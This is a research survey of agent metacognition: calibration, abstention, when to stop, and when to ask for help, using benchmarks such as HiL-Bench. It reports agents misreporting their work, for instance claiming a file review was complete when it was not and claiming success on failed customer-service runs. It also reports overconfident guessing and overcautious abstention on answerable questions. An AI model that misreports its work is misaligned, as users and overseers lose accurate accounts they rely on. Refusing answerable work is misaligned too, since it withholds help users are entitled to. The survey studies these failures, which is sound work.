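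Those figures show that GPT-5.4's chance of success varied between tasks. With the same 65% chance on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on only 0.02% of them, because 0.654²⁰ ≈ 0.0002. Instead, it reliably passed 128 tasks, consistently failed 45 and had mixed results on the other 334. On tasks with mixed results, a user would want the agent to recognise which attempts had gone wrong. pass^k measures the inconsistency but not whether the agent is aware of it.

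Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both averaged about 38%, but Kimi succeeded less consistently. It solved 84% of the tasks at least once, compared with 70% for Opus, but passed all 20 attempts on 3% of the tasks, compared with 14% for Opus. Kimi might suit a user who can check the results and try again, while Opus would be safer for someone who can't.

Microsoft also classified the failed runs. In 77.5% of them on average, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. This is consistent with weak metacognitive control, although an agent may also fail to recover because it doesn't know another way to do the task.

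### Why right-or-wrong scoring punishes restraint

AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models sometimes found the information they needed but declined to answer because they weren't sure it was enough. Poor calibration partly explains this, but under most scoring rules even a perfectly calibrated agent would lose points by declining to answer.

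To see why, suppose that a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −λ. An agent that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − λ(1 − p)

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. Answering is better when p > λ/(1 + λ). If errors cost 1 point, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure. At a cost of 3 points the threshold is 75%, and at 9 points it is 90%. When errors cost nothing the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats an honest "I don't know".

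Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used this argument to explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues proposed that task instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

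*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61, even though it made fewer errors. When the instructions announced a 1-point penalty per error and the scoring applied it, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models improved too. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by never answering, which is a clear sign of overconfidence.

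The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much benchmark scores shape a model's behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that guessing is the expected result of how models learn, and that when they hold back, it is because developers trained them to in the later stages. If so, developers already push against the incentive to guess to some extent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining during training cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the view that rewards matter, but benchmarks influence models less directly than training rewards do, through the choices developers make.

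Better models won't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI's summary of the original argument, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that some questions can't be answered, however capable the model is. An agent faces the same problem when its instructions leave out a fact that only the user knows.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask for something, so a test with explicit penalties is somewhat artificial. They also call their three outcomes (right, wrong and abstain) deliberately simple. An agent's work may not fit these categories, since it may stop halfway and leave something useful behind, or ask a question and then finish. The impossible airline tasks reward restraint even in an agent that doesn't know why it should hold back. The argument applies best to tasks that someone could complete but that this agent, with what it knows so far,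 probably can't.

### Two agents and a hundred tasks

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 70 are clear and 30 have three equally likely readings. Two agents each solve 90% of the tasks they understand, and a solution to the wrong reading never passes. One agent always guesses which reading is meant. The other asks about each ambiguous task and does nothing on it unless it gets a reply.

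Both agents pass 63 of the clear tasks. The guesser picks the right reading on 10 of the ambiguous tasks and solves 9 of those, for a total of 72. If nobody answers questions, the asker stays at 63 and scores nine points lower than the guesser. If somebody does answer, the asker solves 27 of the ambiguous tasks and reaches 90. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on whether the harness includes someone who can reply.

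The order can also change with the penalty for errors. The guesser gets 28 tasks wrong. The asker gets 7 wrong without replies and 10 wrong with them, which gives these totals:

| Penalty per error (λ) | Guesser | Asker, no reply | Asker, with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 63 | 90 |
| 1 | 44 | 56 | 80 |
| 3 | −12 | 42 | 60 |

The guesser and the unanswered asker score the same when λ = 3/7, or about 0.43. This agrees with the formula, since λ/(1 + λ) is then 0.3 and a guess on an ambiguous task has a 30% chance of success. Even a fairly small penalty would therefore be enough to make guessing the worse choice here.

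Even if the benchmark includes someone who answers questions, the completion score isn't a good test of whether an agent knows when to ask. An agent that asked about all 100 tasks would also pass 90 of them, but it would bother the user with 70 needless questions.

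## Does an agent know how well it is doing, and when to stop?

In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition as two layers. The lower layer does the work, such as solving a problem or memorising a list. The upper layer tracks how the work is going (monitoring) and can change it (control). Upreti and colleagues apply this model to agents, where the lower layer is the loop of tool calls and control includes checking a result, switching method and ending the run.

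Either monitoring or control can fail while the other works. The chess example from Mineault and colleagues looks like a failure of control, because Claude Code didn't change its method even after the researchers' repeated feedback had in effect done the monitoring for it.

### How to score an agent's confidence

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and then estimates the probability that it succeeded at each. It says 90% for 50 of them and 60% for the other 50. It actually succeeded at 30 tasks in the first group (60%) and 25 in the second (50%).

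The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bands, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. Here that gives

0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.20.

Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. This agent scores 0.55, so its confidence is only slightly better than guessing for identifying which tasks went wrong.

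An agent can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the reverse. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This person discriminates perfectly but is terribly calibrated. Conversely, if the agent above had said 55% every time, its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC 0.5. Developers can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, but rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. Discrimination matters more when deciding which runs to check by hand.

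AUROC has a weakness of its own, which is that it tends to rise when the task is easy. Strong evidence for an answer also makes it easier to judge whether the answer is right. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. Suppose an agent sorts code changes into faulty and sound. It flags 84% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones. Its sensitivity on the task itself is

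d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2,

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the agent's confidence ratings. If it comes out at 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, meaning that the agent used only part of the available information when it rated its confidence. A ratio of 1 means it used all of it.

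Servajean and Servajean measured this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three simple tasks, such as telling whether a sentence was missing a "the". The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, which is respectable. AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with d′, and in one comparison AUROC and the ratio ranked a pair of results in opposite orders.

Meta-d′ is designed for choices between two answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that with open-ended answers the ratio is near 1 by construction, whatever the model's self-knowledge. Most agent work is open-ended, so the studies of agents use calibration error and AUROC. Meta-d′ could still suit an agent that reviews other people's work and accepts or rejects it.

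### What a bet reveals

The number a model gives when asked for its confidence may have no influence on what it does. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by an entrant in a contest for new cognitive benchmarks, borrows a remedy from economics. Economists often trust what people buy more than what they say they like. An evaluator can likewise offer a model bets and infer its confidence from the ones it accepts.

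Each bet works like the choice between answering and abstaining when errors carry a penalty. A model that accepts a bet risking 3 points to win 1, but declines one risking 9 points to win 1, is acting as though its confidence is between 75% and 90%. This inference assumes that the model is rational, indifferent to risk and trying to maximise its points, and any of these assumptions could be false.

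Letting the model choose its stake is quicker, but the scoring rule then needs careful design. Suppose the model stakes w points, between 1 and 10, and gains or loses exactly that amount. If its chance of being right is p, its expected gain is w(2p − 1), so it should stake 10 whenever it is more than 50% sure and 1 whenever it is less sure. The stakes of a perfectly rational model would therefore show only whether its confidence was above or below 50%.

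In a better bet, the model chooses a number s between 0 and 1, gains 2s − s² if it is right and loses s² if it is wrong. If its probability of being right is p, its expected gain is 2ps − s², which is highest when s = p. A model that is 70% sure therefore does best by choosing 0.7.

Models don't seem to bet like perfectly rational players. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models bet a fictional currency on whether six other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. The bettors were right on 74% of bets of up to 1,000 coins and on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more. The payoffs were even, but a limited bankroll in each round gave the bettors a reason to save large stakes for the surest bets. The size of the stakes clearly reflected confidence, but the bets were on other models' answers, so the result doesn't show that a model knows its own limits.

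### Sixteen models and their weak subjects

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested whether models can use knowledge of their own strengths. The benchmark covers 16 models from eight developers and has four levels:

- Level 0: judging the chance of a right answer in one subject
- Level 1: carrying that self-knowledge over to tasks where the subject is only implicit
- Level 2: predicting success on tasks that combine two subjects
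- Level 3: acting on self-knowledge

Wang wrote 5,000 questions in eight subjects and measured confidence in five ways, each in a fresh conversation. The model could bet on its answer, skip the question, choose between an easy and a hard question, or hand the question to a tool or a person. The fifth measure was how much it hedged when it answered freely.

The models did badly at level 2. On 112 tasks covering every pair of subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right.

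The main level 3 experiment used 597 two-part tasks, with each part drawing on a different subject. A subject counted as weak for a model if the model's earlier accuracy in that subject was below its own median. Wang measured the confident failure rate, the share of weak-subject parts that the model attempted by itself and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gets no information about its strengths | 60.0% |
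| The model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| It sees the scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside software enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that models lack control more than monitoring, and that developers should therefore impose limits from outside. The second row is good evidence that scores alone don't help. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software hands off questions in the model's weak subjects, which leaves the model few chances to fail in them. Handing off every question would bring the rate to zero. The more useful results are that 38.7% of the hand-offs were unnecessary, and that overall success still rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with a helper who was right about half the time.

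Two other results deserve less weight. Twenty people who took a pilot version made no confident failures, but they got nearly all the basic questions right, so they had few weaknesses to manage. The "MIRROR gap" is an absolute difference between two accuracy scores, so it can't be negative. Its being positive for every model therefore doesn't show overconfidence, though Wang reads it that way. The calibration errors, which range from 0.08 to 0.53, are better evidence that many of these models were overconfident.

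### Do models act on their confidence at all?

Some language models use their confidence to decide whether to answer a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round strongly predicted abstention in the second.

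To test whether confidence affects the decision to abstain, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B as it read the questions. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence made it abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more. This suggests at least some link between monitoring and control in this model.

However, the link can be very crude. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the factual questions it had earlier got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. For a Gemma 4 model, the figures were 17% and 14%. GPT-4o abstained too often, and neither model distinguished well between questions it had got wrong and questions it had got right.

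Models also seem poor at adjusting to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 and found almost no change in how often models abstained. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet Servajean and Servajean found that when they described one of two answers as risky, GPT-5 became more reluctant to give it in all three tasks. Perhaps models shift towards a safer answer more readily than they abstain, though these studies used different models and questions.

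### Predicting success before, during and after a task

Answering a factual question takes one step, but an agent has to judge a whole run, including steps it hasn't taken yet. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for such judgements on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. An agent that could read the code but not run it made one prediction before the work began. Further predictions came a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and an agent that reviewed the finished patch made the last one.

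| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the agents' predictions of success and may have made them worse, although the differences in AUROC are within the margin of error. In one task where the patch failed, the agent that predicted beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was that it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance.

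Confidence during the work was no more useful. Claude's average predicted chance of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17% as the run went on, but it fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A rule that ended runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before stating their confidence. This reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. For GPT, the prompt lowered every prediction by a similar amount, and a standard rescaling formula did far better, with an error of 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the prompt lowered confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones, which would mean they got better at telling the two apart, but the sample was too small to be sure.

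These results call for caution for two reasons. Separate copies of each model made the predictions, so they show how well a model judges work by copies of itself, which is only indirect evidence of whether an agent knows how its own run is going. The tests may also be wrong, since OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. In the extreme case where faulty tests had rejected 30 good patches from each model, Claude's true success rate would be 57%, close to its prediction of 61%, but Gemini's prediction would still be 25 points too high.

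Agents did much better at judging their own research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities got above 0.60.

Li and colleagues think the reason is that agents keep changing direction. In one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it combined the clues and found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels. On one of the benchmarks, 87% of runs included at least one such change of direction. They therefore recommend letting a run finish and starting again if the final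 confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting the run.

The contrast with coding may come from the tasks, because a researcher can check a name against every clue in the question, while a patch can look right and still fail a hidden test. It could also come from differences between the models, or from asking the agent itself instead of a separate copy.

Long tasks offer a more indirect way to look at self-correction. Besides the ratio of t₈₀ to t₅₀, Mineault and colleagues give a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

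S(t) = 0.8^((t/t₈₀)^k),

where t₈₀ is the length at which success is 80%. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute, k is 1. A smaller k means that the risk falls as the work goes on. They estimate k at about 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people. On a task ten times as long as t₈₀, the curve gives an 11% chance of success at constant risk, 34% for the models and 60% for people. The human estimate rests on just two points, however, and k is open to the same doubts as the ratio.

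### Five reasons to stop

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. It might have any of five reasons to stop:

| Reason | What has happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Every record has arrived and the totals match | Report the result and how it checked |
| Impossible | It has no tool that can write to the new database | Name the missing tool |
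| Stuck | The import keeps failing for no clear reason | Try another method, or hand over its notes |
| Unsafe | The next step would erase the only backup | Stop before that step and get approval |
| Out of budget | Time has run out with 60% of the records moved | Leave the data usable and report how far it got |

A test should distinguish impossible tasks from risky ones, which may be quite easy to carry out. *AgentAbstain* (2026), for instance, separates requests with contradictory requirements from high-stakes actions that nobody can undo.

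Being stuck is the hardest of the five to judge, because one more try might always work. A simple model shows how an agent could decide. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a task is solvable at all, and that each try at a solvable task succeeds 40% of the time. After n failures, the chance that the task is solvable is

0.5 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.5),

and the next try succeeds with 0.4 times that probability. Let success be worth 100 points and each try cost 5.

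| Failures so far | Chance the task is solvable | Chance the next try succeeds | Expected gain from the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 15.0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 26.5% | 10.6% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 17.8% | 7.1% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 11.5% | 4.6% | −0.4 |

The agent should stop after four failures. The chance of success only goes down from there, so a fifth try will never become worthwhile.

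Following this rule earns an average of 28.1 points per task. If the agent is overconfident and starts out 90% sure that the task is solvable, the same reasoning leads it to make up to nine tries, and its average falls to 20.8. An agent that could recognise impossible tasks at the outset would average 43.8, because it would skip them and never give up on the others.

Real tries are seldom independent, unlike those in the model. An agent that repeats a failed method has much less than a 40% chance of success on the next try, so it should switch methods or stop sooner. A clear error message, such as "permission denied", can also be enough reason to switch or stop after a single try.

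### Tasks that nobody can complete

Impossible tasks make a good test because the right decision is known in advance. To create such tasks, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three models on ordinary tasks and then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This gave them 1,036 tasks. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that over 94% were impossible.

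Each model had instructions to judge whether the task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on in 23.5% of cases, the lowest rate of nine models, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. This rate can be misleading by itself, since an agent that always stopped would get a perfect score of zero. Because the instructions mentioned stopping, the test is better evidence of whether models can spot an impossible task than of whether they would do so unprompted.

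*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested whether agents can tell unsolvable planning problems from solvable ones. In 360 attempts at unsolvable problems, agents recognised that the problem was unsolvable only 32 times (8.9%). At least 13 of those 32 came from a single problem, in which no robot gripper could ever pick up a ball. In 1,440 attempts at solvable problems, the agents wrongly declared the problem impossible only once, so they have room to give up far more readily.

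The planning problems were probably harder to recognise as unsolvable. An agent can notice a missing payment tool just by reading its list of tools, but it may have to reason through many sequences of moves to see that none will work.

### Stopping early and claiming success

Agents also stop too soon. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems. The files fitted within the models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent had seen just one line unique to it.

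Another model then compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate experiment, making agents delegate to helper agents led them to open more files, but when reviews remained incomplete, most of the reports were misleading.

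Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

It isn't clear which part of metacognition failed. The record of opened files was in the agent's context, so it had the information it needed. It may not have checked that record, or it may have tended to report success regardless. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards convincing reports. They note that OpenAI had already tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The exact rates may not carry over to other work, since the researchers used only five scenarios and designed them to be demanding.

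Customer-service agents make similar claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) searched the closing messages of 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs for phrases that claim success. Agents reported success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. Some of these agents may have made the change they described but got a detail wrong, which would be more a failure to check their work than a made-up claim.

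In the telecom tasks the figure was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks can look at the phone and say that it still doesn't work, which corrects the agent before it finishes. This suggests that an outside check helps a good deal, though the telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

Using another language model to catch false claims worked poorly. Advani tried five models as judges with several kinds of instructions, and none got above an AUROC of 0.65, apparently because they gave too much weight to confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

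## Does an agent know when to ask for help?

A question takes up someone's time, but a wrong guess can waste much more of it. Let p be the chance that an agent's best guess is right, L the loss if the guess is wrong, and c the cost of a question. A guess costs (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

If a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes and a question takes 5, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing right is below 1 − 5/60, or about 92%. This rule works only if the agent's confidence is roughly calibrated. An agent that is 95% confident but right 70% of the time will guess, and lose an average of 18 minutes to avoid a 5-minute question.

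The same arithmetic helps an agent choose what to ask. Suppose it is booking a trip and is 80% sure of the date but only 50% sure which seat the traveller wants. A wrong date would waste 120 minutes and a wrong seat 4, and asking a question takes 5. Asking about the date saves 24 minutes on average and asking about the seat saves 2, so the agent should ask only about the date, even though it is surer of it. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply a similar criterion to the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. They separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. That seems right, because a traveller can say which date they meant but can't do much to help a model that misreads the booking system.

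Often the agent could also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records, ask a person, or work on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer, so after enough failures the agent should ask. The probability falls by the same formula that a stuck agent can use to decide when to stop retrying.

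An agent with other work to do can save time by asking for help sooner. Suppose it has 30 minutes of work left that doesn't depend on the answer, and the person takes 20 minutes to reply. If it asks now, the reply arrives while it is still working, so it avoids the 20 minutes it would spend idle if it asked at the end. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, in the coding agent Codex, asks a question and continues with whatever doesn't depend on the reply.

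Deciding when to ask for help is harder when several agents share one person, because each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks questions one agent at a time is optimal. In simulations, their own policy, which evaluates tasks in pairs, cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. Every answer in the simulations was correct, and the software was given the odds of finding the information, which real agents have to estimate.

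### How HiL-Bench works

The best-known test of this judgement is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations. It uses 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, in which the agent turns an English question into a database query. Annotators removed or obscured information until each task had three to five blockers, which are gaps or contradictions that the agent can't resolve without asking someone. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 blockers of three types.

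| Type of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The agent must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | "Countries in the Middle East" could cover several different lists |
| Contradictory information | 22% | A request for statistics on northern California schools names southern ones |

Agents discover most blockers only after they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the description of each database task and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database, it found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

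The agent asks for help by calling a tool named `ask_human`. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles the call instead of a human and compares the question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

Each task also had to pass two checks. Reference models could solve it no more than 5% of the time without the tool, which shows that luck and cleverness aren't enough to overcome the blockers. At least one model had to solve it close to 90% of the time when given every answer at the start, which shows that the blockers are the main obstacle.

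Besides the pass rate, Trinh and colleagues report a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, recall is the share of blockers it resolves by asking, and

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This average stays low if either part is low. In a task with five blockers, an agent that resolves four of them by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

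### What the first models did

The four models tested did well when they had all the information and badly when they had to ask for it. The pass rates below are pass@3, which counts a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
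| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The paper's text gives slightly different numbers. It puts the best "must ask" results at 38% for databases and 12% for software, and software results with full information at 64% to 88%. It also gives average Ask-F1 scores of 40.5% and 37.4%, but the scores in the table average 39.1% and 35.0%. The text probably describes an earlier set of runs, but the overall findings are the same.

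The drop in pass rates makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 41% of attempts. Recall, the share of blockers an agent resolves, is a better measure. On the database tasks, it was 61% for Claude and 14% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task and seldom detected that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them targeted a blocker.

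Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench*, Scale's announcement of the benchmark (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), highlights that this happened in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", meaning runs where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That is nine of just 20 database runs, and Claude had no tool for asking in any of them. When it did have the tool, this happened in eight of 20. Those eight cases are better evidence of weak metacognitive control because Claude could have asked for help, though there are very few of them.

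Trinh and colleagues then trained an open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus at the end based on the share of blockers it found. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, according to Elfeki and colleagues. Training on one kind of task also improved results on the other.

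The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it can't resolve alone. They may be right, but the model could just as easily have transferred the assumption that every task has a few blockers, because both domains use the same tool and judge and guarantee that something is missing. The reward also encourages the model to act on this assumption, since even without the bonus, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a blocker.

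### Newer models and other harnesses

The April results are already badly out of date. As of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 59.0. The scores are unlabeled but are most likely pass@3 across both domains.

Some of the rise may come from changes to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3, up from an average of about 24 across its two results in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has risen from about 20 to 35. GPT-5.4's score has barely changed. But Fable 5.2 is 39 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard, a gap that scoring is unlikely to explain, so at least one leading model can now do this test.

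It is less clear that they have become good at knowing when to ask. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and Qwen's gains show that training on such tasks works. The leaderboard's instructions also tell each agent that a knowledgeable person is available and to consult them about anything it can't resolve. A user who types a vague request into a coding tool doesn't usually add such instructions.

The harness can matter as much as the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools, some of which discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. With an added question tool and forceful instructions to ask, Codex passed 53% and Claude Code 15%.

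For Codex, this looks like a change in propensity, since GPT-5.5 could already recognise many of the gaps but tended not to ask about them. Claude Code responded more to a different instruction, which forbade it to infer a missing answer from patterns in the existing code. That would often be a bad rule in ordinary work, because a good engineer checks how the rest of the project handles something before asking a colleague.

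### When a guess might work

HiL-Bench leaves out the hardest decisions, in which an agent must judge whether a fairly good guess is good enough. It excludes any blocker whose answer an experienced developer could guess, such as three retries or port 8080. That makes p close to zero for every blocker, so under the ask-or-guess rule the agent should always ask. The agent still has to notice that information is missing, which is clearly difficult.

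Every task also contains blockers, so an agent can safely assume that something is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by removing details from only half of the tasks in two simulated environments. In an online shop, for example, it deletes words such as "black" and "leather" from a request. An agent that asks for help on every task will be wrong on the half that were left complete.

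Ask-F1 also doesn't account for how serious mistakes are. Suppose a task has four blockers, each unresolved blocker wastes 60 minutes, and each question takes 5 minutes. One agent asks two questions, both relevant. Another asks 12, four of them relevant, and resolves all four blockers.

| | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions | 100% | 50% | 67% | 130 minutes |
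| Twelve questions | 33% | 100% | 50% | 60 minutes |

The agent with the higher Ask-F1 wastes more than twice as much time. If each question took 20 minutes, it would waste less time than the other agent.

The judge also adds some noise. Measured against human labels, it recognised 91% of relevant questions, so it sometimes rejects a good one. It matches each question to at most one blocker and rejects questions that are too broad, whereas a colleague would probably answer both parts of a double question or ask what the agent meant by a broad one. The advantage of a fixed judge is that every agent is tested with the same one.

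In *AM-Bench* (2026), if an agent asks for something the task needs, its run gets the average result of three runs in which the same model, in the same harness, had full information. This method needs neither a simulated human nor a judgment of how good the questions are. But it is generous, because an agent that asks about one gap and overlooks three others still gets credit as though it knew everything.

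*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) covers more of the middle ground, because many of its underspecified coding tasks can be solved without help. Its setup for asking questions ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with one part looking for missing information and another writing the code. This setup solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent, and came close to the result for complete instructions. It asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which roughly follows the rule if wrong guesses are more likely and do more harm on complex work.

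A later comparison was less favourable. *CONTRA* (2026) gave several methods the same budget of five questions on another coding benchmark and found that the *Ask or Assume?* approach often failed to ask necessary ones. CONTRA is itself a rival method and performed best, so this result deserves some caution.

### Asking too much, or about the wrong thing

Asking more questions helps an agent up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing the agent a moderate number of questions raised average success on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%. Further questions seemed to distract the agent, and results got worse.

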